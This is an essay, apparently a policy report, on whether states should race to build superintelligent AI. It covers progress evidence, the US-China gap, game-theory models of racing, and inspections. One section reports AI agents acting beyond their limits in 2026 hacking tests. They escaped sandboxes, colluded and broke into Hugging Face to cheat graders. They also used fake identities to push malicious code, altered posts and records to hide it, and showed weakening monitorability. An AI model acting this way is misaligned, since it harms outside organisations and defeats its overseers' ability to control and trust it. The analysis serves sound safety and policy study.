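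This is compatible with METR's findings. Models could double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the important ideas. Owen and Bye's result suggests that the models they tested couldn't have sustained an intelligence explosion on their own. But it concerns a single technique, and two newer models have since done better on the same task. Those models already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

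Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise says in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what AI systems can do and make them safe, which is the central danger in Katzke and Futerman's argument, but adds that progress could also slow down. None of these measurements shows how fast research on control is moving. If AI sped up that research as much as it sped up AI development, people wouldn't necessarily fall further behind, except where a test or a political decision takes a fixed number of months.

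### The size of the American lead

Faster research gives a country an advantage over its rival only if the rival doesn't speed up too. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and progress then doubles in speed in the United States alone. A year later, the Americans have made two years of progress at the old pace and the Chinese have made one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen. If Chinese progress also doubles in speed, the gap stays at six months. METR studied one American company, so its figures can't show whether China is speeding up too.

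Even a constant lead can mean a large gap in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a country about seven months behind has models that can handle 7-hour tasks when the leader's can handle 27-hour tasks. That gap might matter a great deal in a cyberattack. But the follower reaches 27 hours about seven months later, so the leader's advantage would be decisive only if the follower couldn't defend itself in the meantime.

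Computing power is the best reason to think the lead could grow. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, which Aschenbrenner expected to be the main constraint, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. The United States would be much better placed to have an intelligence explosion if it required vast numbers of experiments or millions of copies of an AI researcher.

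However, this comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. China could spread a project over several data centres, and much of the American capacity serves ordinary customers. The chip gap would also matter less if a rival stole the finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than developing it. For every 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that the Americans ran at Colossus 2, a rival that had stolen the system could run about 700 at a site the size of Horinger.

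## How well today's AI systems are controlled

Nobody has a superintelligent AI to test, so the nearest evidence is how well developers control their current systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that, during tests of hacking skills, AI agents had acted against outside people or companies without being told to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

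In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, could break into software. Each agent had a practice target inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was supposed to work alone without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways to exchange messages and get onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, taking credentials, some private data and some of the company's code.

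Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated and 700 of them joined the attack. Some assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the rest useful information. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group cheat.

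The cheating gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the right answer by a shortcut. They wrongly believed that a grader would also check how they had got it, so they kept looking for a way to fool the grader. This is a real case of an AI system aiming for high marks instead of what its trainers wanted. The agents also collected passwords and access, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, though both investigations trace this back to the test.

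OpenAI found that its own training had probably encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The responders took the service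 offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked before OpenAI learned, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff began to investigate only on 19 July, after another alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. They connected the two cases on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

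OpenAI then cancelled the test, shut down the research model and cut most of its research systems' connections to the outside. It is adding separate layers of isolation so that an agent can't get out by breaking just one barrier. It is also using AI monitors to read agents' reasoning during training and tests. It wants the monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff to pause the work if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

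According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce its models' tendency to attack computer systems in this test more than a hundredfold. This is less reassuring for a state than for customers, because a state would probably want to use its most powerful AI without the restrictions meant for the public.

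### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to check its own past tests. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed that Claude had broken into their systems, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic hadn't noticed either until it checked its tests.

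AISI's case differs because nothing escaped. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

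In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test itself, so a general security tool caught it. AISI had an earlier warning, when a model in another hacking test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. A mistake had made that test impossible to solve. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

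After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, so it could resume most of the paused tests.

AISI gives several reasons for caution. It saw only a small number of events, under unusual conditions. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone because it hadn't thought that was necessary. It also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world and when they thought everything was part of the exercise. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had all they needed to solve the challenge properly.

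### Whether people can see what an AI system is doing

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written down what they were doing and why. Most current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers often have a second model check this text, the first model's actions, or both, and flag anything that looks wrong. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought catches more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that the leading models can generally, though not perfectly, be monitored.

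Today's level of control may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for AISI, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. They are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when a researcher asks them to. When AISI told models to try to escape weak simulated sandboxes, newer models more often avoided detection by a monitor that saw only their actions.

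The models were following instructions in these tests, so the results show what they can do, not how often they would do it unasked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved". AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

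Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor. If so, a fall in reported incidents could hide a rise in undetected ones. Suppose this year's agents misbehave ten times in every 10,000 runs, and monitors catch nine. Next year's agents misbehave five times in as many runs, but monitors catch only two. Reported incidents would fall from nine to two, while missed incidents would rise from one to three.

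Monitors also have to run in the right places. In October METR reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons less. The smaller model costs more to run. A company or state in a close race might be less willing to pay that extra cost than one that feels safe from its rivals.

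### AI systems that work on safety

Even if AI makes AI systems harder to oversee, it might also help people control them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic. AI agents working as alignment researchers tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

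This result is one of the best reasons to think control could improve as fast as AI does. A developer could run thousands of such researchers at once, and they would be most useful during an intelligence explosion, when people would have the least time. The result is also evidence that AI can speed up more than just the dangerous part of AI research.

But the experiment concerned failures that researchers could already measure. If a model flatters its users in 40% of conversations, an agent can try a hundred fixes and keep whichever lowers that figure most. Researchers have no such figure for a hidden aim that a model reveals only once it is strong enough to resist. Somebody would have to judge whether a line of research was likely to find that aim, and so far AI systems are poor at that kind of judgement.

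*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

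With 92 pairs, random guessing would get 46 right on average and the best model got about 55, so a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the result. The experts also disagree with one another fairly often. Still, the newer models are better at almost everything else, and these results don't suggest that they are getting better at choosing safety research.

AI systems can already do much of the work on a safety problem once people have chosen the problem and a way to measure success. A state that wanted them to make an ASI safe would also need them to notice problems nobody had thought of, or would need human experts who could keep up. AI systems might help with chosen problems long before they can find new ones, and the state could easily mistake the first ability for the second because the measured failures would keep going down.

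### What governments can see for themselves

As far as the public record shows, officials learned about the Hugging Face attack from the two companies' announcements, much as the public did. The voluntary review that Washington set up in 2026 covers models before release, but OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. AISI recognises the problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), where it writes that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It hopes to work with companies on better practices but does not seek to impose requirements on them.

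Outside investigators can help, but they see only what the company allows. METR's team had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, supplied the records and could remove any non-public information from the final text. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The team couldn't question the research model. It also had so much to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

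METR says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and shared more data whenever the team asked. It also admits to a conflict of interest that any invited investigator would have. If its report was too harsh, other companies might not invite outsiders after the next incident, and METR considered this when it drafted and edited the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but an inspector who doesn't need an invitation, such as a tax inspector, wouldn't have this conflict.

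The two August reports seem to disagree about whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI states that, as far as it observed, none of their attempts changed the records that its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it examined, although every case it noticed was a small trial. OpenAI and METR may be using different definitions, but a government that had only the published reports couldn't find out whether they were.

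Access to confidential data helps outside reviewers check a company's claims about its AI. After seeing such data, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic may have made an honest mistake, because this effect is hard to measure, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capability as imprecise and frequently inaccurate. But a government that relied on the report would have thought it had more time than it did.

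The European Union has more legal power over AI companies than most governments. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both cases would concern the agents that got out of their test environments.

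These investigations would be an important test of whether a government can find out what happens inside an AI company without being invited. The Commission may not succeed, since some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in October. The investigations would also come about five months after the incidents, and the Commission knew what to ask about because the companies had disclosed them.

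A national project would solve part of this problem, because officials could enter the laboratory, but AISI's experience suggests that access isn't enough. AISI is a government body with skilled staff and full control of its own tests, yet its agents acted against real people for about three days before anyone noticed. A secret project would also lose some of the help that OpenAI had. Hugging Face could announce the break-in publicly, and OpenAI could share information with it and identify the source. If a secret military AI broke into a company's systems, the company would not know whom to contact, and the project's staff might hesitate to explain why they were asking about the break-in.

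### What today's failures imply about ASI

Many of the failures in July were ordinary security faults. OpenAI let large numbers of agents share a password. Its on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Warnings from one team did not reach the people who needed them. AISI left its agents free to use the internet and gave some of them a task with a mistake in it. Human hackers exploit faults like these every day, and organisations can fix them within weeks, as OpenAI and AISI did. Such faults would also be dangerous with an ASI, but they don't show that an ASI would be uncontrollable.

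Other failures would get worse as AI systems became more capable. The agents found software weaknesses that the software's makers didn't know about, and a better hacker will find more. They kept trying for days, and the same persistence makes an agent useful for long projects. They shared what they learned, so a barrier had to stop all of them. Suppose a sandbox has three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of attempts. An attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. But if 700 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets out is about 50%, and it can then tell the others how it did so.

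More capable models might behave better in some ways. A model that could solve more of its tasks honestly would have less reason to cheat, and one that understood its instructions better would make fewer mistakes about what people wanted. But the Hugging Face attack suggests that better understanding may not be enough, since the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. Better training might still teach models not to do this, and OpenAI has begun to train its models against it.

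The incidents don't settle whether a state would keep control of an ASI. People who expect it to can fairly point out that the incidents happened in tests with weakened safeguards, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all able to halt such tests when they decided to. People who expect the AI to take control can reply that the agents got this far although they were nowhere near superintelligent. But a team that keeps control of today's agents does so partly because it can read their reasoning, understand their plans once it looks, and switch them off before they can do much about it. An ASI might remove all three advantages. A team that loses control of today's agents may have been careless in ways that a better-prepared project would avoid.

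The incidents are probably better evidence about the builders than about ASI. OpenAI and AISI both take these dangers seriously, both had earlier warnings, and neither was at war. AISI writes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A government racing to ASI would have to revisit such judgements much more often, with more at stake each time it stopped to do so.

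## Whether a state should race if it may lose control of what it builds

A government could take all these failures seriously and still decide to race, because it expects a rival to build ASI if it doesn't. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when racing makes sense. Their models differ, mainly in what the rival would do if the government held back.

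### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

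A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Suppose two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Suppose also that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. In the model, each team then cuts its precautions to half the full level, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams thought a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster, neither would cut its precautions at all.

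Less obviously, information also increases the risk. It rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams learns its own skill, and it is also 67% if both teams learn each other's skill as well. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take them too. On this account, precise public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI could make a race more dangerous, although they might also calm a government that had overestimated the threat.

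The teams in this model can choose how careful to be, but they can't call off the race, which is the option a state that fears losing control would want to consider first.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI presents states with a trust dilemma, in which each state likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

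They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is read first. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, a lone racer would get 0 and the state that held back would get 2, so neither state would ever have a reason to race.

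Suppose the United States thinks there is a chance q that China will hold back. If the United States holds back too, its expected payoff is 10q. If it races, its expected payoff is 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when 10q is more than 1 + q, so the United States should hold back if it thinks q is above one in nine (about 11%), even if it thinks China will probably race.

That is a very low bar, but it depends on numbers that Katzke and Futerman chose only as an illustration. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be 50% confident. If a lone racer got 11, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. If a lone restrainer got −10 instead of 0, the United States would need to be 58% confident. The original figures make a race almost as bad as falling behind alone, which Katzke and Futerman believe but advocates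 of racing do not.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when one game becomes the other. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents dangers such as war, misuse and loss of control.

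For example, suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Each country has a 50% chance of coming first if both go at the same pace, but a 70% chance if it accelerates alone. Accelerating alone therefore gains it an average of 16, which is 20% of the 80-point difference between first and second. If the shared harm is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

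These payoffs also determine how much trust a state needs, which is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost. With a shared cost of 20, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will. With a cost of 160, 10% is enough. So showing that the race is a trust dilemma doesn't by itself show that a state should hold back, because the confidence it needs could be almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

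*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for mutual restraint to be stable. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, restraint can be stable once a builder has a 10% chance of causing it. If catastrophe would be 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough.

A state can't lose the race if its rival is holding back, so how bad losing would be doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The wish to win can create that dilemma, but fear of a Chinese victory only raises how much trust the United States needs before it will hold back.

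### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would race. The United States is about to build an ASI and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. China would then either lose control of its ASI or use it to dominate the United States, and the American government considers these equally bad. The United States builds its ASI because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from not building.

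The conclusion depends on treating Chinese domination as no better than human extinction. The following calculation, which is not in Katzke and Futerman's paper, drops that assumption. Suppose China's project also has a 10% chance of losing control, and let the harm to the United States be 1 from Chinese domination and K from extinction. If the United States builds, its expected harm is 0.1K. If it doesn't, its expected harm is 0.2 × (0.1K + 0.9), or 0.02K + 0.18. Building is better only if K is less than 2.25, so a government that thought extinction three times as bad as Chinese domination should not build.

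Other figures give very different answers:

| Chance that the US loses control | Chance that China builds if the US doesn't | Chance that China loses control | Building is better only if catastrophe is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 2.25 times as bad as domination |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 3.5 times as bad |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 9 times as bad |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.64 times as bad |

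On these assumptions, if China were certain to build and just as likely to lose control, the United States should always build first, since holding back wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely. But if haste raised the American risk of losing control to 30%, as in the last row, building would make sense only to someone who thought domination was worse than extinction.

Some people have thought it better to die than to live under an enemy's rule. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

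The table leaves out any benefit from winning. If winning were as good as domination is bad, the figure in the first row would rise from 2.25 to 13.5. The table also leaves out the risk that racing would start a war or make China more likely to build a superintelligent AI. Including either risk would lower the figure. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to settle the question, but advocates of racing should be able to give their own rough estimates.

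### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model in which one state may be ahead of the other. It has four variables:

- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, measured against the value of winning safely
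- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build ASI, which makes the result more of a lottery

Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both states, while one that wins while pausing has no chance. Roussel and colleagues draw the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on this scale. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. The 15% is a rough compromise between answers to different questions.

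Suppose that the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low. By the paper's formulas, if the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the gain from a safe win, each state races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If the loss is between 1.6 and 8.9 times the gain, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. They call this Trust, and it is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. If the loss is more than 8.9 times the gain, each state pauses even if the other races, which they call Safe Harmony.

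The remaining situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states raced, and a catastrophe would be 2.5 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader pauses because it would still have a 62% chance of winning. The other state races because the leader's pause has given it a real chance of winning.

Subversion partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead, since only the state ahead can risk being careful by itself. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race and about 6% if the leader pauses. But the leader's caution doesn't make its rival careful, and a leader that pauses has a 38% chance of losing.

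Greater uncertainty makes a pause more attractive. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers both thresholds, so the case for pausing is stronger if James Fearon is right that ASI wouldn't provide decisive power over a nuclear-armed rival.

In the model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing ASI with the greatest possible care, so it can still win. If two states are level and one pauses while the other races, the one that pauses has an 18% chance of winning. A state that stopped development would have no chance, so the model makes pausing alone look more attractive than stopping alone would be.

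Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, which would bring the world closer to a stable moratorium. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit the following month, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and governments may also now expect more from winning the race. The outcome in the model depends on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the value of winning, so if both seem larger than they did in 2023, the states may be no closer to stopping.

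### Racing in spite of ruin

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states may race no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. In Tan's model, a state compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival deploy first. An uncontrollable AGI would ruin both states whoever built it, and the chance of this is the same in either case. The expected harm from ruin is therefore the same for both options, so it does not affect the state's choice.

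Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 5 to the state that deploys it first, deployment costs 1, and there is a 90% chance that the AGI will be safe. If it isn't, each state loses 100. The state that deploys first can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 − 1, or −6.5, while a state that lets its rival go first can expect −10. Deploying first has the smaller expected loss, so a rational state deploys. It would do so if a safe AGI were worth more than about 1.1, but it could expect a net gain only if a safe AGI were worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

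Under nuclear deterrence, a state that does not strike first normally survives, so it has more reason to wait the more destructive a nuclear war would be. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting does not protect a state because its rival deploys anyway.

The result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that if one state waits, there is some chance the other will too, in which case both get 0. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 35%. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 3.5%. So if the rival might stop, a larger catastrophe makes restraint easier to justify.

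Tan knows that the conclusion depends on the stage of the race. The RAND model describes a choice that states make before the race begins, whereas Tan's describes states already racing, each expecting the other to continue. The algebra can't determine whether two states deep in a race could still stop, because that depends on their governments. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with an equally bleak game, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Even in that game, adding shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

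Tan's model also explains why people who fear a catastrophe might race harder. Suppose the American government thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and China's has only an 80% chance. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, this difference adds 10 to the expected benefit of deploying first. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the loss. China may make the same calculation about the United States, though at most one of them can be right about whose AGI is safer.

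As one remedy, Tan suggests that states agree in advance to share the prize. If the loser received half, neither state would have a reason to hurry. In the example above, giving the loser about 48% would be enough to delay deployment until it was worth the risk for both states together. Aschenbrenner's deal would come from a country that was already winning, but both states would have to believe this promise before the race was over. A winner with decisive power could keep everything, so the promise would be hardest to believe when racing is most tempting.

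### Where the chance of control comes from

In all of these models, the winner's chance of controlling its ASI is an assumption rather than a result. Armstrong and colleagues set it equal to the winner's level of precaution. Katzke and Futerman use 90% in their example. Tan assumes that the chance rises towards certainty the longer researchers work on safety. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful winner always keeps control, although Aguirre, one of the co-authors, expects any winner to lose control.

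Even in Tan's model, assuming a lower chance of a safe AGI can reverse the advice. The harm from ruin cancels out, but the chance of a safe AGI doesn't, because only a safe AGI is worth having. If that chance falls from 90% to 1%, the smallest prize worth racing for rises from about 1.1 times the cost of deployment to 100 times. If it falls to zero, no prize is large enough. A government that relies on Tan's argument therefore still has to ask whether it would control what it built.

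If control were certain, the case for restraint would be much weaker. War and tyranny at home would still be good reasons to hold back, but a state could reasonably hope to avoid both. People disagree about whether the state would stay in control or the AI would take over, and each model represents that disagreement with an assumed number.

The models also treat control as something a state either has or lacks when it deploys an ASI. They don't cover a government that wins the race, controls its ASI at first, and then hands over its decisions to it during the next ten years.

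### Leaders and citizens

A state's leaders make its choices. Roussel and colleagues admit that treating a country as one rational actor leaves out the games people play within it. For instance, a party that faces a presidential election every four years may care more about what happens before the next election than about the country's long-term interests.

A leader may also weigh the outcomes differently from the public. Suppose most Americans think extinction would be 20 times as bad as Chinese domination, because they care about their children and grandchildren. Their president expects that China would imprison or execute her, so for her the two outcomes are about equally bad. The threshold in the first row of the table is 2.25, so the citizens would want to hold back, while the president would want to build and could sincerely believe that she was protecting the country.

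A reader's comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a more personal motive for racing. An ASI might cure ageing, so somebody in power who gets it soon could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubts that this influences government officials much, but thinks it might well influence the heads of AI companies. An elderly executive and a twenty-year-old who agree about the risks could sensibly disagree about whether to wait ten years.

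But leaders also have more to lose than most people if an AI takes control, because they hold power now. A dictator has good reason to be wary of building a rival he can't remove. The head of a democracy might worry that whoever runs the project will use the ASI against her. Leaders' self-interest could therefore support restraint if they believed the danger was real.

Foreigners bear the risk as well. Tan points out that even a state that fully counts its own losses will deploy too early, because it ignores its rival's losses. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice, once for each state. The catastrophe would also harm the rest of the world's nearly 200 countries, almost none of which would have any say in whether the United States or China took the risk.

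### Whether states could check on each other

In a trust dilemma, even imperfect inspections can help states. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 70% chance that China is keeping to an agreement, and inspectors would detect a violation 80% of the time. If they find nothing, Washington should raise its confidence to about 92%. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 20, a country needed to be 80% confident before it held back, so a clean inspection would change Washington's decision.

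Inspections can also reveal secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. That is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't in use throughout the economy, but neither is true of AI in general.

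Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about ASI. They expect that a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. No economy depends on ASI yet, because it doesn't exist. States could keep their military AI away from the sites that inspectors visit. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in chips could catch some of what satellites miss.

This 2024 argument now looks weaker. Companies already use commercial AI models to help build the next ones, so an intelligence explosion might begin in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing. Foreign inspectors would need at least as much access to company data as METR had at Anthropic, and American companies would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors that access.

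A ban might also become harder to enforce over time. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make an ASI project easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build ASI on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore give researchers several valuable years to work on control, but it probably wouldn't last indefinitely without much more intrusive inspections.

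The timing of an agreement matters too. Abraham and colleagues also study a version of their game in which countries repeatedly choose their pace until one of them gets AGI. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works if AGI is probably still a long way off and both countries earn more in the meantime at the normal pace. It is much weaker when AGI might arrive next month, because a country that cheated could win before its rival had time to respond.

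Inspections late in a race could even be dangerous. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race at first, when each state can see that its rival is years from success. But if inspectors reported that the rival was about to succeed, the state that was behind might rush to release an unsafe AGI. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine might help, because they would report only whether a state was following the rules, not how close it was to success.

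States would also have to decide how to respond to a violation. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the shared fear of a race may be enough to make states comply, provided their leaders understand how dangerous it would be. That seems optimistic, since leaders who understand the danger might still doubt that their rivals do.

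Joint research on safety would require less trust than limiting AI development. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if attempts to set limits fail, and whoever built ASI first would then know more about how to control it. The research wouldn't stop states from racing, but it would help reduce the probability of losing control, on which all the models depend.

### What the United States and China have said

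After a summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack, and Washington could have used the channel to explain quickly.

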